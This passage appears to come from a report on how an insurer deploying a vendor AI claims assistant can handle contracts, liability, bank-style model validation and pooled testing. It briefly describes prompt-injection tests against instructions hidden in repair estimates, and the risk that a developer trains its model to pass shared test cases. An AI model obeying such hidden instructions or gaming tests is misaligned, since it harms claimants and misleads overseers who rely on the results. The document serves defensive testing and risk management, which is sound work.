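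The insurer might instead claim misrepresentation, which generally requires a false statement that led the insurer to sign. OpenAI's report in the card that Astra resisted nearly all hidden-instruction attacks in its tests is a statement of fact about those tests. If OpenAI had invented the result, the insurer might have a claim, and many legal systems do not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. But if the result is accurate, the statement is still true even if the assistant then obeys a tenth of the instructions hidden in repair estimates. A description of catastrophic risk as "low" is even harder to challenge, because it is largely a judgement.

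Even a deployer that wins its claim may recover little. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the insurer pays $300,000 a year for the model, and the assistant's misreading of one exclusion costs it $5 million before anyone notices. The insurer could recover at most $300,000, or 6% of its loss. The cap also lets a developer offer the same terms to a customer drafting emails and one deciding insurance claims. If the developer had to cover each customer's full losses, it would need to know how each one used the model and charge accordingly.

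An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's claim against the customer. In late 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered business customers one for certain copyright claims. It would help the insurer if a publisher sued over text the assistant had written, but not if a claimant sued over a wrongly refused insurance claim, which is the more likely dispute.

The insurer should therefore use negotiations to get information and early warning, which are easier for a developer to give than compensation. It could ask for a named model version, notice before the developer changes or retires it, and prompt warning of serious faults. It should also get written permission to test the service and share the results with an outside evaluator, since some developers restrict testing. Punzi and colleagues point to sample clauses it could start from, including a set for public purchasers drafted with the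 European Commission's support. A mid-sized insurer may not persuade a leading developer to change its standard terms, but it will then at least know which risks it is keeping and can limit what the assistant is allowed to do.

### Who answers to the customer

The insurer's contract with the developer does not bind claimants, who will normally bring their claims against the insurer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website explained that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

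In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also did not expect a customer to check one part of the website against another.

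The tribunal did not decide whether any supplier of the chatbot was also at fault, or whether Air Canada could recover the money from one. No supplier was a party to the case, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts. Although the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology. An insurer whose assistant wrongly told a claimant that a policy covered flood damage would have trouble blaming the developer.

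Some later American rulings have let claims proceed against companies further up the supply chain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including one that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The mother alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. Her argument would be weaker against a developer that only sold access to a model on standard terms.

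Workday sells hiring software. In 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims against the company to proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated, but the rulings suggest that a vendor takes on more legal risk when its product helps make decisions than when it supplies a general tool. A firm that builds a product on Claude and sells it to insurers is closer to Workday's position than Anthropic is.

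### Would making developers liable improve safety?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical analysis to show why making developers pay for accidents might not lead to safer models. In the analysis, one developer sells a model to several competing firms. It first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates fees with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. In its basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, and the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

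Let n be the amount of safety training data the developer uses and k the amount a firm adds. Each firm's combined level of safety is

S = k + n^ρ

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general training carries over to the firm's own task. The firm chooses k to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of its own training:

L / S^β + λk

L sets the size of the accident costs, β how quickly they fall as safety improves, and λ the price of each training example. The firm aims for a target level of safety, S*, and adds only what the developer has not already provided:

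S* = (βL / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

k = S* − n^ρ, or zero if the developer has already reached the target

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is $10,000, β is 1, ρ is 0.5 and every example costs $1 for the developer and the firms alike. Each firm's target is then 100 units of safety. Suppose also that there are 160 firms, that they pay a fixed subscription, and that the developer's bargaining power lets it capture half of any benefit it creates. The developer profits most by buying 1,600 examples, which provide 40 units to every firm. Each firm adds the other 60 itself.

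If the developer bought 6,400 examples, it would provide 80 units and each firm would need to add only 20. This would cost the developer an extra $4,800 and save the firms $6,400 in total. But the developer could recover only half of that saving, $3,200, through higher fees, so it would lose $1,600. Each firm therefore duplicates work that the developer could have done more cheaply for all of them. The firms would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but this does not happen when each negotiates separately.

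In this example, the products are equally safe either way because the firms make up the difference. But if the developer already provides more safety than the firms would seek on their own, any further improvement depends on the developer. Tsoy also finds that competition pushes firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, though very strong competition can leave them with too little profit to invest.

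In an extension, Tsoy makes the developer liable as well. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, only the fees change. The developer charges more to cover its new costs, and the firms can afford to pay because their own costs have fallen. If the law creates additional liability, safety spending rises when training can prevent most of the accidents. Spending can fall when many accidents are unavoidable, because the extra cost makes the whole business less profitable.

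A minimum safety standard raises safety in this analysis, but a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market or lead firms not to use the model. These results assume that enforcement is perfect, that firms are all alike, and that everyone knows how spending on safety affects accidents. The last assumption fits the insurer's situation least well. If a developer knows that its model fails on insurance documents and the insurer does not, the fee cannot reflect the risk. A developer's willingness to accept liability for a specific fault would then be some evidence that it does not expect the fault, because the promise would cost more to a developer that did.

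## Bank supervisors' guidance on models bought from vendors

A contract may entitle the insurer to a developer's test results, but the insurer still has to work out how to use them and what to do if the developer shares very little. US bank supervisors have given advice on both problems. Banks bought models to score loan applicants, detect fraud and price securities long before generative AI, often from vendors that kept the code secret. The OCC had guidance for examining credit-scoring models by 1997. A bank that lends on a faulty score loses its own money whoever wrote the code, so supervisors did not accept secrecy as a reason to skip testing.

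### What the 2011 guidance asked for

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the text.

The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which requires that the people who review a model know enough to find its faults, have no stake in approving it and have enough authority to get it changed. A model's developer is an important source of information, but a bank should not treat the developer as objective or as its only source.

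Supervisors told banks to require developmental evidence from a model's vendor, meaning an explanation of the model's components, design and intended use. The vendor also had to provide test results and say where using the model might cause problems. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model. Without the code, it would depend more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input slightly to see how the output moves) and benchmarking (comparing the output with another model's). It also had to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers, and plan for losing the vendor.

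Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes can reveal errors even when a bank can't see the code. Suppose a vendor predicts that 2% of borrowers in one score band will default. A bank lends to 5,000 of them, and 150 default instead of the predicted 100. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The bank has shown that the score is too optimistic for its customers.

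If a bank could not test a model properly before using it, it was to record that fact, tell its managers and limit the risk in other ways.

### What is in force in late 2026

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, and the three federal bank supervisors replaced it with a shorter text. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still treats validating vendor products as important. It says a bank should understand a vendor model's design, data and performance, and keep checking its results. But the section on vendors no longer tells banks to require evidence from the vendor or to plan for losing the vendor.

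Supervisors expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's version of the old guidance generally exempted only banks with less than $1 billion. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for not following the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. The president of the American Bankers Association welcomed the update and said supervisors had often judged banks' use of AI under the old framework, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. There is a case for the exclusion, because the guidance covers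 models that produce quantitative estimates, and a generated summary of a claim, for example, is not a quantitative estimate. But banks get less advice about generative and agentic AI, which they understand less well than the models the guidance covers.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here essentially means AI, a change of name that follows an executive order. The framework calls for stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt validation to models whose answers vary or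 whose suppliers update them continuously.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. A sensible bank will probably prepare for examiners' questions anyway. State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

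Separate guidance from 2023 covers banks' dealings with all outside suppliers. Supervisors proposed a looser replacement on 11 September 2026 and took comments until 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for information a supplier cannot share. Whether this is reasonable depends on the factor. A strict limit on payments can make up for missing tests of payment errors, but a supplier's good reputation cannot. The bank would remain liable for what the supplier does when performing regulated banking activities.

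### Singapore's advice on bought AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises insurers as well as banks, covers third-party AI in more detail. Its *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes how selected banks managed the risk. Most applied their controls for in-house AI to bought AI as far as they could. They also made up for missing information with extra tests, prepared for a supplier's failure and revised their contracts. Some new clauses covered audit rights and required suppliers to announce when they added AI to a product.

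That last clause covers a risk that American guidance on vendor models largely leaves out. A routine update might add AI summaries to the insurer's existing claims software, and handlers could start relying on them before anyone realized there was a model to validate. In November 2025 the Authority proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents.

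### The procedure applied to the claims assistant

The 2011 procedure is still the more useful checklist, even though American bank guidance does not bind the insurer. The insurer can carry out much of the procedure through the interface that any customer uses.

| Step | What the insurer can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental evidence | Read the system card and usage policy | Any tests on insurance documents, and the exact version tested |
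| Sensitivity analysis | Change one fact in a claim file and compare the recommendations | Nothing more |
| Benchmarking | Run the same claims through a second model | Permission, if the terms restrict testing |
| Comparison with outcomes | Compare recommendations with fresh decisions by experienced handlers | Nothing more |
| Monitoring | Rerun old cases and record when handlers overrule the assistant | Notice of changes to the model and filters |
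| Loss of the vendor | Keep a manual process and a tested alternative | Notice before the model's retirement |
| Soundness of the design | Very little | A full explanation, which even the developer may not have |

Sensitivity analysis can't cover every possible input to the insurer's model. A credit model with ten inputs, each at five levels, has about 9.8 million combinations, and a computer could try them all, but nobody can list every way of wording a repair estimate. The insurer should therefore test changes whose correct effect it knows. Moving the date of a flood from the last day of cover to the day after should turn a payment into a refusal, while changing the claimant's name should have no effect. As with regression tests, the insurer should run each version more than once.

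For benchmarking, the insurer can use GPT-6 Astra, the other model on its shortlist. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort", and this can happen when two models share errors. Suppose each model makes the wrong choice between paying and refusing on 5% of claims. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of claims, and about 0.3% of the recommendations on which they agree are wrong. If half of each model's errors are shared, they disagree on only 5% of claims, but 2.6% of the recommendations on which they agree are wrong.

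The guidance also told banks to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff reject a model's output. If handlers review 400 recommended refusals in a month and overturn 60, the override rate is 15%, but that counts only the errors they noticed. If a second handler, who has not seen the assistant's advice, rechecks 100 of the 340 accepted refusals and finds eight wrong, about 27 of the 340 were probably wrong, and the assistant's error rate on refusals is nearer 22%. Without the second check, a falling override rate could mean either that the assistant was improving or that handlers had stopped reading carefully.

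The insurer's plan for losing the vendor should name a substitute and account for the backlog an outage would create. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and its handlers can process 600 without the assistant, a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 2,000. The insurer should also keep its test cases and their correct answers on its own systems, so that it can check a replacement quickly. A second model that it already uses for benchmarking would be a partly tested replacement.

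The last row of the table has no good equivalent for a general-purpose model. In a credit model, a reviewer can ask why each variable is included and whether the borrowers in the development data resemble the bank's own. Claude has no comparable list of variables, and nobody can say whether training data on almost every subject are representative of motor claims in one country. The 2026 guidance says that benchmarking a model, or measuring how it reaches its output, may be more practical than examining its theory, but a customer without the weights can do little to measure how the model reaches its output.

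The insurer can rely less on reasoning it cannot inspect. It could require the assistant to quote the policy clause behind every recommendation, and use ordinary software to confirm that the clause appears in the policy. This would catch invented clauses but not misread ones, so handlers would still have to check how the assistant interpreted each clause.

### What firms do in practice

There is little public evidence on how well firms validate the AI they buy. The best survey, the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that third parties supplied about a third of the AI uses that firms reported. It also found that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. These answers are self-reported and two years old, and a firm can understand a model without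 having tested it. They still suggest that many firms would struggle to produce the developmental evidence that SR 11-7 described.

American evidence from 2026 is mostly about what supervisors ask. By June they had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* lists questions about whether a system can reach data outside its remit, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. It says most banks cannot answer with confidence. CIMCON sells risk-management software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the point about subcontractors is sound, because a bank may know nothing about the developer behind its vendor's product.

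*What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community banks rely on vendors to keep up with AI and that their executives want regulatory standards for the added risk.

### Cost and paperwork

Many small firms could not afford a full programme, but a small test can still be useful. If an experienced handler needs half an hour to decide a closed claim afresh, 300 claims take 150 hours. If a random sample of that size contains no serious errors, the rule of three puts their true rate below about 1%. Testing 3,000 claims, as in the earlier example, would take 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person. A small insurer could reasonably settle for the smaller test if the assistant only drafts summaries. The 2011 guidance already allowed less complex banks to manage without in-house modelling specialists, provided they chose suitable models.

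The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer. Independent Banker's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* describes banks with hundreds or thousands of outside suppliers, and no bank examines a thousand of them closely. Supervisors themselves want their new guidance to steer examiners away from "check-the-box exercises". In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), industry groups complain that examiners apply the existing guidance inconsistently, and describe a shift from validating in advance to managing risk in real time.

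That shift makes sense for a model that may change the week after its validation. But monitoring detects a wrongly refused claim only after the claimant has been harmed, so it cannot replace testing before launch. Monitoring can also become a formality, since a firm can ignore a dashboard as easily as a report.

The 2011 guidance suggested that a better sign of serious validation is a record of cases in which reviewers' findings changed a model or its use. The insurer can make such changes more likely by deciding before the test what result would stop the launch. If it agrees in advance that no more than 2% of refusals may be wrong, a result of 3% is hard to explain away. The OCC's investment-grade test for bonds depends on examiners asking for a bank's reasons, and an insurer's board could also ask its validators for theirs.

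### Pooled testing

The remaining objection is that thousands of firms would repeat the same work. PYMNTS's *Reusable FinTech Certification Could Streamline Bank Due Diligence* (2026) reports that banks already repeat one another's work with technology suppliers. Lucy's *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (2026) reported in August that the FDIC has been discussing a remedy with trade groups. An independent body would set standards, and suppliers could volunteer for certification.

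Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a draft plan from July for a standards-setting body. Independent assessors would check suppliers and products, including specific models, and the body would keep a registry of those that passed and continue to monitor them. Banks could still use suppliers not on the registry. The FDIC would probably provide the first funding, but the draft left open who would pay later. Jaeger's *New standard-setting body created* (2026) reports that a voluntary organisation with a similar aim, the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, began work in November.

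If suppliers pay for certification, the assessors will have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies. Clark Hill asks whether certification might become a requirement in practice, which would make it a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense. Mittal (2026) objects in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* that no certificate can cover risks that arise only when two particular companies work together. RobotCorp had this problem with DeepMind's safety case.

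Deployers could instead pay for a pool of their own, and the proposed bank guidance would expressly recognise consortia of this kind. Some tests are nearly the same for every insurer, such as whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a repair estimate. If building a good set of these attacks takes 2,000 hours, 200 insurers working separately would spend 400,000 hours. If they shared the work equally, each would spend ten hours. If the terms of service allow it, the pool could also report failures to all its members without asking the developer's permission. It would have more bargaining power than one mid-sized insurer to get those terms changed.

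Pooling results from ordinary claims is less useful than the large totals make it seem. If each of the 200 insurers tests 3,000 random claims on the same version and none finds a serious error, the members can be 95% confident that the average rate of serious errors across the pool's 600,000 results is below about five in a million. But a member that specialises in unusual farm policies still has only its own 3,000 results for those policies, so it can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.1%. Members also configure their assistants differently, so a clean result under one insurer's instructions may not hold under another's.

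A pool can also spread a mistake to all its members. If its test attacks are all in English, 200 insurers may launch assistants that nobody has tested against attacks in Polish. A developer that sees the test cases could train its model to pass them, so the pool would need to replace the cases regularly and ban such training by contract. Each member should also write some cases of its own, run them before seeing the pool's results, and give the pool any that the model fails.
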